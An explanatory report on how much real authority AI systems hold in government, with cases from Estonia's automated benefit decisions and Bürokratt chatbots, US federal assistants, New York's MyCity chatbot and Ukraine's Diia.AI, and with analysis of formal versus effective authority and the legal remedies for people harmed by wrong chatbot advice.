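# AI Agents in Government since 2024: What Authority They Actually Hold

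## What it means for an AI system to hold government authority

Government authority is the power to make binding decisions about what a person or company may do, must do or is owed. Ministers, agencies and officials hold it because a constitution, statute or decree gave it to them, and courts can hold them accountable for how they use it. In the 2020s, several governments have announced AI systems in roles that sound as if they carry some of this power. Albania named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement, Estonia has set up a network of state assistants, and the United Arab Emirates plans to run half of its government on AI agents. Some systems only answer questions, while others file applications, rate contractors or draft bills. The law on public decisions is a better guide to these differences than the systems' titles.

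### Decisions and the offices that answer for them

Citizens mostly encounter government power through administrative decisions, in which a public authority settles someone's rights or duties in a particular case. Estonia's *Administrative Procedure Act* (2001) defines such a decision as one that regulates an individual case and aims to create, alter or extinguish rights and obligations. Tax assessments, building permits and benefit refusals all qualify. Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also includes approving a drug for market and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. It excludes a chatbot that only directs people to government websites.

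In a bound decision, the law fixes the result once the authority has established the facts. For example, an agency must pay a claimant who meets the conditions and refuse one who does not. A discretionary power leaves the authority a choice between several lawful results. *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (Pilving and Mikiver, 2020) gives examples from Estonia, such as whether to order the demolition of a building and where to put a landfill. Officials making these decisions must still weigh the relevant facts and interests, and explain their considerations in the written decision.

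The distinction matters for automation because a program can apply a fixed rule far more easily than it can weigh interests. German federal law reflects this by allowing a fully automated decision only where a specific legal provision permits one and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation", meaning room for its own assessment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, found only a few practical examples, including broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration. They also note that even a bound decision can be difficult if it depends on a phrase like "prevailing public interest", which a simple algorithm cannot interpret.

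Delegation is the lawful transfer of a power from the body that holds it to another. A ministry may pass a power to an agency, and the head of the agency may authorise an official to sign. Each recipient can answer for the result. Under the Riigikogu's Act, only a competent authority can issue a lawful decision, and "authority" means an agency, body or official with a legal mandate. A written decision normally carries the name and signature of the head of the authority or someone the head has authorised. It must give reasons and explain how to challenge it. Officials must step aside when a relative is a party to the case. Someone who loses a benefit therefore has someone to sue, reasons to contest and an office that can correct the mistake.

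Software fits none of these roles. In Pilving and Mikiver's view, a decision an institution makes with an algorithm always formally belongs to the institution, which may use a computer much as it uses a traffic light. Estonian courts take the same view. Nyman-Metcalf's *Estonia* (2026) describes a 2023 case about school places in which the Tallinn Administrative Court held that whoever orders a tool and sets its parameters is responsible for getting them right.

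Strictly speaking, an agency that automates its decisions still holds the power to make them. It changes how it exercises that power but delegates none of it to the program. How far this description applies is disputed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which deals with Australian law, raises a constitutional doubt about handing core government functions to autonomous systems without meaningful oversight, because the constitution assumes that office-holders are human. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) is more permissive and takes its conditions from administrative law: stated reasons, settled procedures and public participation. There is also a practical reason for doubt, because an agency can be formally answerable for thousands of decisions that nobody in it has read.

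### Five levels of authority

A single benefit application can show all the steps between answering a question and settling a claim. *Automated Decision-Making in The EU Member State's Public Administration* (Zolkin, Chochia and Hoffmann, 2023) sets out the conditions for Estonia's unemployment insurance benefit. The applicant must have registered as unemployed, have at least 12 months of insurance within the previous 36, and generally have lost her job involuntarily. Suppose an applicant has 14 months of insurance and lost her job when her employer closed.

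| Level of authority | What the system may do | What happens to the application |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Supply facts or explanations | The system explains the 12-month condition to the applicant, or shows an official her insurance record. The official works out the result. |
| Recommend | Propose a result | The system checks the three conditions and proposes a grant. An official decides. |
| Execute on request | Carry out an act that a person has ordered | The applicant tells the system to apply, and it fills in and files the form. An official still decides the claim. |
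| Decide subject to review | Issue a decision that an official or a court can change | The system grants the benefit and notifies her. Had it refused, she could challenge the refusal. |
| Decide finally | Issue a decision that nobody can reopen | The system grants or refuses, and no official or court can alter the result. |

An agent that files a form decides less than one whose recommendation an official is likely to follow, but it can do harm sooner. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the general point that once agents execute actions, their failures are unwanted actions instead of bad advice. An official can ignore a poor recommendation, but a wrongly filed application may already have started a procedure.

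"Inform" also covers both explanations to the public, which don't change an applicant's rights, and summaries for officials, which can influence a decision. For that reason, the Government of Canada applies its rules on automated decisions to scores and summaries that reach an officer during a case, even when the officer makes the final decision.

The Estonian benefit system operates at the fourth level, and its decisions include instructions for contesting them. The fifth level is hard to reach in a state whose courts can review the administration. But Zolkin and colleagues note that an uncontested decision becomes binding when the deadline passes. A wrong refusal at level four therefore has much the same effect as one at level five if the claimant never challenges it.

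These levels measure authority, which is different from autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents' autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) distinguishes which decisions an agent may make (its authority) from how independently it makes them in practice (its autonomy). An agent could work unsupervised all night on a research memo and have authority only to inform, while a program that only checks three conditions against state registers can determine whether a household has an income next month.

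### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is what a law, decree or rule permits a system to decide or do. Effective authority is the extent to which outcomes follow the system's output in cases where officials would have decided differently without it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a similar distinction in the economics of organisations, between the right to decide and actual control over decisions, and models how one party can hold the right while another has the control.

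In their model, a superior learns enough to judge a project for herself with probability *E*, and her subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. An uninformed one accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, because her own choice might be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although he has no right to decide anything. Overload lowers *E*. If a program replaces the subordinate and produces an informed recommendation on every file (*e* = 1), but the official has time to study only one file in ten, the recommendations on the other nine go through unexamined. The analogy is loose, since the subordinate in the model pursues private benefits and a program errs for other reasons, but a shortage of time is enough to produce the effect.

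Habit can also give an AI system authority. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe "automation bias", the tendency to overrate algorithms and trust them blindly, and warn that officials may stop exercising the discretion the law gives them.

How often officials agree with a system is a poor measure of its effective authority, because they might have made many of the same decisions without it. In an invented example, an AI system examines 1,000 benefit claims and recommends refusing 200. Officials refuse 190 of these and approve the other 10, so they follow 95% of the recommended refusals. Without the system, the same officials would have refused 150 of the 200 and approved 50, including the 10 they did approve. The system therefore changed 40 outcomes, or 4% of all claims if the other 800 would have ended the same way regardless.

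Most of the 95% is agreement, because officials would have refused 150 of those people anyway. If they had been inclined to refuse all 190 on their own, the rate would still have been 95%, but the recommendations would have changed no outcomes. Here, the officials' unaided judgement differed from the recommendation on 50 claims, and they followed the recommendation on 40 of them, or 80%. This invented system therefore had a great deal of effective authority over the cases where it could make a difference.

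These figures don't show who was right about the 40. To find the crucial number, the 50, an agency would have to let officials decide a sample of claims without seeing the recommendation, because its records of reversals don't include that number.

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this difficulty in a case about Schufa, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and landlords. The Court held that a score itself counts as an automated decision when a bank relies on it so heavily that it significantly determines the refusal of credit. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one commentator's objection that the ruling replaces a clear test, whether a human took part, with a question of influence that may be hard to prove. The objection is fair about proof, but the older test would treat all 190 refusals in the example as human decisions, regardless of what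 influenced them.

### Automated decisions before language models

Governments gave computer programs authority well before the current wave of announcements. In 2019, according to Pilving and Mikiver, Estonia's legislature authorised automated decisions on tax, environmental fees and unemployment insurance. These are administrative decisions that an information system issues without an official acting in the case. The tax provision, part of the Taxation Act published in the state gazette, Riigi Teataja, took effect on 1 January 2019. It lets the tax authority issue decisions "without the direct intervention of an official". An electronic seal replaces the signature, the decision no longer has to name the official who prepared it, and a minister lists the kinds of decision that qualify. Nyman-Metcalf mentions entries in the value-added tax register and repayments of excess tax.

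The Unemployment Insurance Fund received its power on 15 March 2019. Its program follows fixed rules. It checks whether and why the applicant's employment ended, then counts her months of insurance in another state database. It grants the benefit if she meets all three conditions and can refuse, with reasons, if she doesn't. Zolkin and colleagues argue that this is lawful because the Fund has no discretion in applying the conditions and the applicant's opinions cannot change the register data. Their argument is weakest when the data are wrong. The employer enters the reason for the dismissal, and a worker who disputes it may be able to object only after the refusal arrives.

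The Fund began automatic grants on 25 October 2019 but did not begin automatic refusals until 14 February 2023. This fits earlier Estonian practice. In 2018 the country's Supreme Court told ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, that the automated decisions it had described were all favourable, and that an official decided whenever a system could not approve an application.

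The software company Finestmedia says the system makes about 1,350 automated benefit decisions a month. It also says that a member of the Fund's board used to confirm each package of decisions with a digital signature, which the new system replaced with a digital stamp. Removing this human step considerably increased the program's formal authority, but perhaps increased its effective authority much less, since signing a package hardly amounts to reviewing each claim.

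Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, also makes automated decisions using fixed rules, not rules derived from machine learning. Estonia has relied on separate authorisations for each field. Its bill on automatic procedure and a Supreme Court ruling against automated logging permits both address this piecemeal approach. Even so, an unnamed program in a benefits office can lawfully refuse someone an income, so it can hold more authority than a chatbot with a minister's title, which may have no power to decide anything.

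### What language models and agents add

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates text in response to text. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out several steps towards a goal, rather than only replying with text. The Estonian benefit program needs its facts in database fields, whereas a language model can work from a claimant's letter, a doctor's report or a tender document, and can write reasons for a result.

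That removes a technical barrier that had long existed alongside the legal one. A fixed-rule program could not weigh the public interest in a landfill, so a ban on automating such decisions had little practical effect on agencies. A language model can write a fluent assessment of the landfill, and whether an agency may act on it without an official now depends much more on the wording of the law, which varies. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022, for example, omits the federal restriction of automated decisions to cases without discretion and relies instead on safeguards such as regular checks of the algorithms.

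A language model's output is also harder to predict. Someone can read a fixed rule and work out beforehand how it will treat 11 months of insurance, but a language model may answer differently when the same facts are worded differently. In a 2020 article, Pilving and Mikiver made a related argument about machine learning in general. They wrote that tests cannot cover every situation, so an agency cannot be sure that a learned system will stay within the law. They also thought it naive to expect that software could soon handle legal language or reasoned debate. That view has aged badly, though their argument about testing has held up better.

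An AI agent can respond to one request with a chain of searches, judgements and filings. An official who approves the last step may never see the earlier choice that decided the matter, so human approval can be weak evidence of who controlled the result.

Five questions help to separate a system's title from its power:

1. What did the government announce? A press release may describe a plan, a trial or a working service in the same words.
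2. What power does the legal text grant, and to whom? Often the recipient is an agency that may use software, and the software itself receives nothing.
3. What can the system do without a human step? Filing a form, ranking a bid and issuing a refusal are very different answers.
4. Who can override it, meaning depart from what it recommended or did? A right to override is worth little to an official who lacks the time or the information to use it.
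5. How many people does it affect? The useful count is of decisions that the system issued or changed, which can be far smaller than the number of people who have used it.

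## Chatbots that answer questions: Estonia's Bürokratt and US agencies

Chatbots that answer questions have the lowest of the five levels of authority, but they are the government AI systems most people are likely to encounter. Estonia is trying to build a single network of chatbots for the whole state. US agencies have mostly bought or built their own, for staff as well as the public.

### One question through Bürokratt

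Bürokratt is a network of chatbots on the websites of Estonian public bodies. The Information System Authority (RIA), a state agency, develops the software, and each institution runs its own copy. The name combines the word for bureaucrat with *kratt*, a creature of Estonian folklore that works for its master. In a 2020 vision paper, the government imagined people dealing with the state by talking to a virtual assistant instead of searching separate portals. Beta tests took place in 2020 and 2021, and the official launch followed in 2022, according to *Democratic Legitimacy of algorithmic public services across Citizen–System Interfaces* (França, 2026).

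Estonia's ministries settled on separate chatbots that can pass questions to one another, although a single chatbot for the whole government would have been simpler to use. The *Report on auditing discrimination and bias within Estonian public sector ADM systems* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, explains that data protection law requires data to stay with the institution that collected it. Ministries therefore could not lawfully build a central store to query.

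Suppose a woman on the Tax and Customs Board's website asks, in everyday Estonian, how to renew her identity card. In the full design, a central classifier (a program that sorts questions by subject) sends her question to the chatbot of the Police and Border Guard Board, which issues identity cards.

That chatbot searches the sources the police board has chosen, such as its guidance pages and frequently asked questions. It gives the most relevant passages to a large language model, which writes a reply based on them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. For general questions, Bürokratt also draws on legislation in the state gazette and articles on the state portal, eesti.ee. The reply cites its source, so the woman can check it.

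If the chatbot can't answer, a customer service employee takes over the conversation. The employee can also look up the user's records after asking her to log in through the state's authentication service. RIA described this arrangement in *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade* (2024), a government transparency form that it completed in early 2025. The chatbot leaves the conversation before any personal data appears, so the language model never receives it. The model can explain how to renew a card, but the employee has to check whether a particular user's card is ready.

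The classifier is the least certain part of this account. In early 2025 RIA still listed referral between institutions as a next step, which would start as a way to redirect a conversation and later become automatic. *Läbipaistvad ja privaatsed TI-assistendid riigisüsteemides* (Liutkevičius, 2025), a set of slides by the head of an AI and innovation unit, reported good progress on the components needed to get the network running, which implies that it was not yet running in September 2025. In June 2026 RIA's *Artificial Intelligence* described an assistant that finds information and directs people to a customer service representative when it gets stuck, but did not mention routing between institutions, so the woman in the example might still have had to find the police board's website herself.

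### From fixed answers to a language model

For the older Bürokratt, an institution's staff wrote a set of answers and trained the program to recognise the questions that belonged to each. The software, built on a free chatbot framework called Rasa, looked for the closest match to what a user typed and returned the prepared answer. It struggled with dialect, slang and words it misread. Staff had to add new questions by hand and revise the answers whenever a rule changed.

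The language-model version needs no such training. An institution gathers and tidies its source material, and the model can then handle questions that nobody anticipated. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes lower maintenance as a main reason for institutions to switch. It also reports that RIA, the developer, thinks the new version gives better answers.

The switch also means that an institution approves the chatbot's sources instead of its sentences. Under the old system, an official could read every sentence the chatbot might produce, and the main risk was a correct answer to the wrong question. A language model writes its own sentences from the approved sources. It may retrieve a page about first-time applicants when the user wants to renew, or combine two rules that apply to different people.

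Liutkevičius presented the new version as answering only from institutions' own data and so avoiding "hallucinations", or made-up material. Restricting the sources does reduce that risk, but RIA's own assessment in *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade* put the likelihood of incorrect information at medium and named outdated data as one cause. The assessment came some months before the slides, so RIA may have improved the system in between. Neither document gives an error rate.

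Institutions mostly check the answers after users have received them. Staff review conversations and correct the source data when they find a mistake, and users can leave a rating and a comment. These checks help later users but do little for someone who has already left with a wrong answer, unless they noticed the mistake themselves.

RIA rated the possible effect of a wrong answer on users' rights as low, reasoning that Bürokratt mainly informs and redirects, and that people can ask for an employee or use other official channels. It also stated on the form that the system had no role in decision-making. The bias audit similarly found that the chatbots made no automated decisions and that the risk of bias was very low. Yet the auditors also found no shared standard of fairness, no tools for assessing bias and no equality impact assessments. Each institution had to deal with any bias in its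 own chatbot, and the experts the auditors interviewed had not considered the subject before.

Language was a more obvious source of unequal treatment, because the chatbots worked only in Estonian. The auditors pointed out that foreigners face more obstacles than Estonian speakers because they don't know how the country's institutions work. A second version, planned for 2025, was to add English and Ukrainian.

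### Adoption, cost and a yellow rating

Bürokratt has spread steadily, although the counts use different units. RIA reported 11 institutions in early 2025. In May that year, *Ülevaade tehisintellekti lahenduste loomisest avaliku sektori asutustes* (2025), a review by the national audit office (Riigikontroll), counted ten. The government's chief data officer counted 18 organisations in October 2025, and by March 2026 Bürokratt ran in 22 "service environments", a measure that may count one organisation more than once.

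These totals include both the older chatbot and the newer language-model version. In September 2025, according to Liutkevičius, the language-model version was live on one institution's website and more than ten others were testing it. Apolitical identifies the first site as id.ee, RIA's own electronic identity service. So most of the 18 organisations counted a month later were probably still using the older chatbot.

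Institutions pay little to join Bürokratt. The software is free, and hosting in the state's cloud costs about €150 a month per institution, plus a charge for using language models. Hosting for 18 institutions costs about €32,400 a year. Development cost far more. The state had spent over €6 million by May 2025, or more than €600,000 for each of the ten institutions then using it, though that average will fall as others join. These figures exclude the hours institutions spend preparing their data, which Riigikontroll considered decisive for the quality of the answers.

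There is little evidence of what the spending has achieved. Apolitical, whose favourable case study was written partly by AI, concedes that few figures on outcomes are public. RIA said that legal obstacles and data scattered across institutions made it hard to add up savings in time or money. It planned to begin measuring user satisfaction in 2025. Riigikontroll found that most of the state's AI tools were still in testing and had not brought substantial savings, better services or faster decisions, but it did not report results for Bürokratt separately in that finding.

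According to the same review, 35 of the 48 institutions that answered the auditors' survey were using or had used ChatGPT. Officials began using a foreign commercial chatbot for their own work faster than their institutions adopted the state's chatbot for the public.

In November 2026 Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs published 14 trustworthiness assessments of widely used AI and cloud services. It advised institutions, companies and residents not to use three of the services, which nra.lv's *Tieslietu ministrija Igaunijā rekomendē izdzēst šīs trīs aplikācijas no telefona* (2026) identified as DeepSeek, Botastico and Qwen. The ministry put Bürokratt on its yellow list, for services to use with caution. Деловые ведомости's *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and Claude were also on that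 list.

Silver Traat, who heads RIA's AI and innovation department, replied in Äripäev's *Ministeerium* (2026) that a yellow rating does not mean a service is unsafe or forbidden. That is a fair reading of a middle category, and the rating took no power away from Bürokratt. Advising caution with its own information service is still awkward for the state, because people expect to need less caution with an official chatbot than elsewhere.

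França's thesis at the University of Tartu is about who controls the Bürokratt network. She searched public documents from 2020 to 2025, including strategies, technical reports and press articles, for links between Bürokratt and four sources of democratic legitimacy: elected politicians, the organisations taking part, citizens, and democratic rules. The strongest links were to elected politicians, through ministries and national AI strategies. Organisations appeared mainly as adopters or technical partners. Citizens appeared prominently as users and beneficiaries, but much less as people who could contest the system or influence how it is run.

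Her method relies on documents, so it can't show whether users feel powerless. But she did find a practical gap. A user can rate an answer with a number and a comment, while someone who receives an administrative decision gets reasons and instructions for challenging it.

### Assistants for US government staff

The first large wave of US government chatbots was for employees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the AI inventories of 11 agencies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. All AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110, so the generative share went from about 6% to 25%. An inventory entry may be a small trial or a tool used by thousands of employees, so the counts are a better measure of how widely agencies are experimenting than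 of how important the tools are.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and property for the federal government, started by giving about 1,500 of its own employees access to a chatbot in March 2025. In August it opened USAi, a platform on which other agencies can try models from several companies without paying GSA. Employees can use it to summarise documents, draft text and write code, and managers can compare how the models perform. USAi has no power over the public, and officials can discard anything it drafts.

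The Defense Department works on a much larger scale. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform for roughly three million military, civilian and contract personnel, and it reported more than a million users by February 2026. These figures measure access and use, and give little evidence of how much authority the AI holds in practice.

In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced Elsa, a language-model assistant that helps employees summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and review plans for clinical trials. CNN reported in July that, according to employees, Elsa sometimes invented studies or misrepresented research. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that it could hallucinate. Its use was voluntary, and in December the agency said that more than 70% of staff had used it.

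Elsa does not approve drugs, but a reviewer who asks it to summarize 400 side-effect reports does so to avoid reading them all. If the summary leaves out a cluster of liver injuries, the reviewer has no obvious reason to look for it. An invented citation is easier to catch because a search for the study finds nothing. Omissions may well be the greater danger with this kind of tool, and the FDA would have to compare summaries with the full files to find them.

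In January 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, who investigates the department independently, warned about two chat tools that clinicians could use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The inspector general found that the veterans' health service had no formal mechanism for identifying, tracking and resolving the risks these tools posed to patients. The warning concerned the department's ability to notice injuries and did not document any. Errors can go unreported because a doctor may correct a false statement in a draft note without reporting it, or may miss it entirely.

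### Telephone agents and the tax service

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits, and many of its callers are old or ill. In 2025 it expanded its use of an AI agent on its national telephone line. The agent asks why a person is calling, answers common questions and is supposed to pass other callers to an employee. It does not award or stop benefits, but it can determine how hard it is for callers to reach the employees who do.

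*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* (Darius Tahir, KFF Health News, 2025) describes a call by John McGing, who wanted to know how to prevent overpayments to his son that the government might later reclaim. The agent kept giving stock answers to more general questions than his, and pressing keys did not help. He reached an employee only after the system appeared to malfunction. Former officials told Tahir that the agency had tested the technology under the previous administration and shelved it. One call can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a specific question with money at stake can cause trouble when it sounds like a common one.

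The wider effect is difficult to judge from SSA's statistics. The agency's inspector general reviewed the telephone figures in December 2025 and found them accurate. The average time to answer had fallen from about 30 minutes in January 2025 to about 7 in September. But the measure counts callers who accept a callback as having waited zero minutes. For example, if 40 callers hold for 20 minutes and 60 accept a callback that comes an hour later, the official average is 8 minutes, but callers wait an average of 44 minutes to speak to an employee.

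The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has used voice and text bots since 2022. In 2023 it said they had helped more than 13 million taxpayers avoid waiting on the phone. The bots mostly answered questions, but callers who proved their identity could also set up a payment plan.

The IRS has a similar problem with measurement. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent watchdog inside the agency, objected that the IRS reported an 88% "level of service" for the 2024 filing season, although employees had answered only about a third of all calls. The rate leaves out many callers whom the system sends to automated lines or who hang up before they join a queue. Some of them may have needed only an automated answer, but the agency can't assume that of everyone who hung up.

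In November 2025 the IRS also began to introduce Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents, in its legal office, its appeals office and the Taxpayer Advocate Service. Salesforce said the tools would help with searching and summarising cases, and were not authorised to make final decisions or pay out money. Although they are called agents, their formal authority is close to Elsa's. Their use in the appeals office still deserves attention, because taxpayers go there to have a person take a second look at their case.

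### New York City's MyCity chatbot

The best-documented case of wrong official advice comes from New York City, which launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website in October 2023. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages, so its design broadly resembled that of the new Bürokratt.

Colin Lecher of The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, tested New York City's chatbot for *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The chatbot wrongly answered that landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. City law forbids landlords to reject tenants because of the source of their income and has required most shops to take cash since 2020.

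Ten of The Markup's staff separately asked about the vouchers, and all ten got the same wrong answer. A chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, whereas a clerk who misunderstands a rule misinforms only the people at one counter, and a colleague may correct the mistake. People who get the same answer from the chatbot as their friends did may also take that as confirmation.

Lecher chose questions to test the system, so his results don't show what proportion of all its answers were wrong. He also didn't count business owners who broke the law because of it. But his questions were ordinary ones for a landlord or a shopkeeper, and the system failed to give the correct answers even though they were available from the city and it had access to official sources.

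Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the errors but kept the chatbot online as a pilot. The city strengthened its warnings and told users not to treat the answers as legal advice. This conflicted with the service's purpose, since a business owner who asks whether she may refuse cash is asking about the law. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", put its cost at about half a million dollars and announced that he would end it to save money. MyCity had stayed online for almost two years after Lecher published his findings. Language models improved a great deal in that time, so the chatbot's error rate is a poor guide to what a well-built system could achieve in late 2026, but the legal position of someone who relies on a wrong answer has changed much less.

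### How a wrong answer can cost someone a right

A chatbot's answer is not an administrative decision, so a person who is harmed by acting on bad advice has none of the protections that come with such a decision.

A landlord who relied on MyCity's answer might turn away a tenant with a voucher. He would risk a penalty, but the tenant would lose the home without learning why he refused her. The website's warning and rating button could not help her because she would not have used the chatbot.

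Advice can also stop a person from applying. The US Supreme Court decided such a case in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981). In 1974 Ann Hansen asked an SSA employee whether she could receive a benefit for the mothers of a deceased worker's children. He wrongly said no, and she left without applying. About a year later she learned that she was eligible, applied, and received payments going back 12 months, the most the law allowed. She then sought the earlier payments she would have received if she had applied on the day she first asked. The Court refused because the law required a written application and the employee's mistake did not excuse her from filing one.

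No official refused Hansen's claim during that first year, so a table of SSA decisions would not include the conversation that cost her about a year of benefits. Her case also counts against RIA's assessment that wrong information has a low effect on rights. That assessment may be right for most questions about identity cards, but it would be wrong for a question about whether a benefit exists or about the last day for challenging a refusal. Estonian law generally allows 30 days for a challenge, so someone who is told "60" may find that the refusal has become binding.

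Congress later softened the rule for Social Security. Since 1989, a person who failed to apply because of misinformation from SSA can ask the agency to treat the date of the bad advice as the application date. Under the regulation, the misinformation must have come from an SSA employee acting in an official capacity. It is uncertain whether the telephone agent would count. A claimant could argue that it speaks for the agency on the agency's own line, while SSA could reply that software is not an employee.

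A chatbot might make it easier for claimants to prove what the agency told them. The regulation gives preference to written evidence, and Hansen had only a conversation to point to. A chatbot can produce an exact record, but the record helps only if the agency stores it and the claimant can get a copy months later.

Tax law has a comparable gap. The IRS must cancel a penalty caused by its own wrong advice, but only if an officer or employee gave the advice in writing, in reply to a specific written request, and the taxpayer had supplied accurate information. *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), a study by Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky for a federal advisory body, uses the word "simplexity" for guidance that presents complicated law as though it were simple. Such guidance helps many people who would otherwise have none, but Blank and Osofsky worry that it can also depart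 from the law without warning, and that people who can't afford an adviser are the most likely to follow it.

Private companies can find it harder to disown their chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The principle that an organisation answers for its software matches the Estonian courts' view of automated decisions. Hansen's case shows that a government may be responsible for the mistake and still not owe the money, when a statute sets the conditions for payment.

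Both RIA and SSA rely on the usual safeguard, which is access to a person. Bürokratt hands a conversation to an employee when the chatbot gets stuck or the user asks for one, but a confident wrong answer does not prompt either. The woman who asked about her identity card would not think of asking someone else unless she doubted the reply, and she would have little reason to doubt a fluent reply with an official source beneath it.

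The safeguard also depends on having enough employees. Agencies introduce chatbots partly to reduce the routine enquiries their staff handle. If an agency then cuts its staff in proportion, it will usually have too few, because the chatbot has taken the simple questions and left the harder ones. McGing's question about overpayments, for example, needed an employee with time and specialist knowledge. To protect callers like him, an agency could publish how long people wait to speak to someone, including those who accept callbacks, and have employees check a random sample of the chatbot's answers that showed no sign of difficulty.

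## Assistants that complete a transaction for a citizen

A chatbot can explain how to get an income certificate. An assistant that can act also finds the form, fills it in and sends it for the user, which puts it at the third level of authority, execute on request. The most prominent working example is Ukraine's Diia.AI, part of Diia, the state's app and website for public services. Since September 2025, it has supplied official documents to people who ask for them in a chat.

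An assistant that can act for a citizen can complete an incorrect transaction before the citizen notices. It also has to work with personal records. Estonia's Bürokratt avoids doing so by handing the conversation to an employee.

### From a request to a document

An income certificate typically takes six steps:

| Step | What happens | Who or what does the work | What the step settles |
|---|---|---|---|
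| Identify the person | She signs in with an electronic identity | Login system | Whose records the service may open |
| Obtain consent | She asks for the certificate and agrees to the use of her data | The user | Whether the transaction goes ahead |
| Fetch the data | The service queries a state register | Government database | The figures on the certificate |
| Fill in the form | Her details go into fixed fields | Rule-based software, using the request as the language model understood it | Which document she gets, and for what period |
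| Submit the request | The form goes to the issuing service | Rule-based software | The date of the request |
| Issue the document | The service checks the conditions, then produces the certificate or refuses | Rule-based software | Whether she gets it |

The only decision about the user's entitlement comes at the last step, and older, rule-based software can make it. The language model mainly helps earlier, by matching the user's everyday sentence to the service they want.

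Diia.AI keeps these two kinds of work separate. According to Apolitical's case study *Diia.AI*, the system replaces identifying details with neutral placeholders before a request reaches the language model. The model interprets the request without receiving the sender's identity, and a secure government layer then matches the response to the right person. Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, wrote in a launch article also titled *Diia.AI* that data from state registers stays out of the cloud model. A filter also blocks suspicious or harmful messages.

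If this account is complete, the model never handles the income figure and so cannot change it. The user's message is harder to protect. Software can easily replace a name or a tax number, but a user may also describe her village, her illness and her husband's job, and those details together could identify her.

### What Diia.AI can complete

Diia.AI started on the web portal with one service, the income certificate. It ran on Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the developers adapted to Ukraine's public services. On 14 May 2026 the government added the assistant to the mobile app. *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, listed three services there: a certificate of residence for an adult, one for a child, and payment of traffic fines. The ministry still described the assistant as an open beta and named the model only as Gemini.

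These services take little effort to use. Veronika Dovhaniuk writes in *"Diia" launched its own AI agent in the application* that parents tick the children whose certificates they need and download them from the chat. For a traffic fine, the assistant shows the amount, the date and the details of the violation, and sends a receipt after the user pays.

The portal version began accepting spoken requests in July. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Just say your request* (2026) lists what users can ask it to do: explain services, look up their own sole proprietorship, check their insurance record and order an income certificate. Between them, the two versions could therefore complete four services in mid-2026, although the portal assistant could give advice on more than 150.

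For everything else, Diia.AI only gives guidance. It can tell someone whose home has been hit about eRestoration, the state's repair scheme, and explain how to send photographs and an application to the commission, but it can't award the money. Some publicity blurred the difference between guiding a citizen and completing the transaction. In May, Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates* quoted a ministry statement in which a user writes "I need to get a subsidy" and the AI then "handles all the bureaucratic work". Subsidies were not among the services the ministry had launched six days earlier.

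The slow growth has practical causes. Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the AI centre at the Ministry of Digital Transformation, said in the ministry's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025) that the hardest parts were scaling the system, connecting it to registers, managing the load and keeping it secure. He added that 20 services accounted for 70% of all requests in Diia, so the team would begin with the ten most popular. A fairly short list of services could therefore cover much of what people want, and the four so far are a partial step towards that.

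### Millions of users, far fewer documents

The government reports user numbers more often than completed transactions. Early on, Digital State UA, a government website, reported more than 35,000 users and over 1,000 documents. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026) reported more than 200,000 users and over 6,000 certificates by March 2026. Both reports imply about three documents per 100 users, so most people were evidently asking questions and using the portal assistant mainly as a chatbot.

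The later totals are a better guide to ordinary use than the launch-day figure, because people try new things on launch day. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *A global case study from Google* (2026) reports that a quarter of all income certificates came through the chat that day.

Diia's app reaches many more people than the portal, with over 22 million users compared with about 6 million a year. RazomUA's *Million in a Week* (2026) reported a million users of the mobile agent about a week after its launch. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) gives the latest figure, three million in the first month. The portal assistant had reached more than 350,000 people by June and received two million messages.

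EconoTimes, which took its number from the ministry, describes the three million as people who used the agent to generate records and pay fines. Given the ratio on the portal, reading this as three million completed transactions would be risky. The share of users who complete a transaction may well be higher in the app, because the assistant sends drivers the fine and the payment link without being asked.

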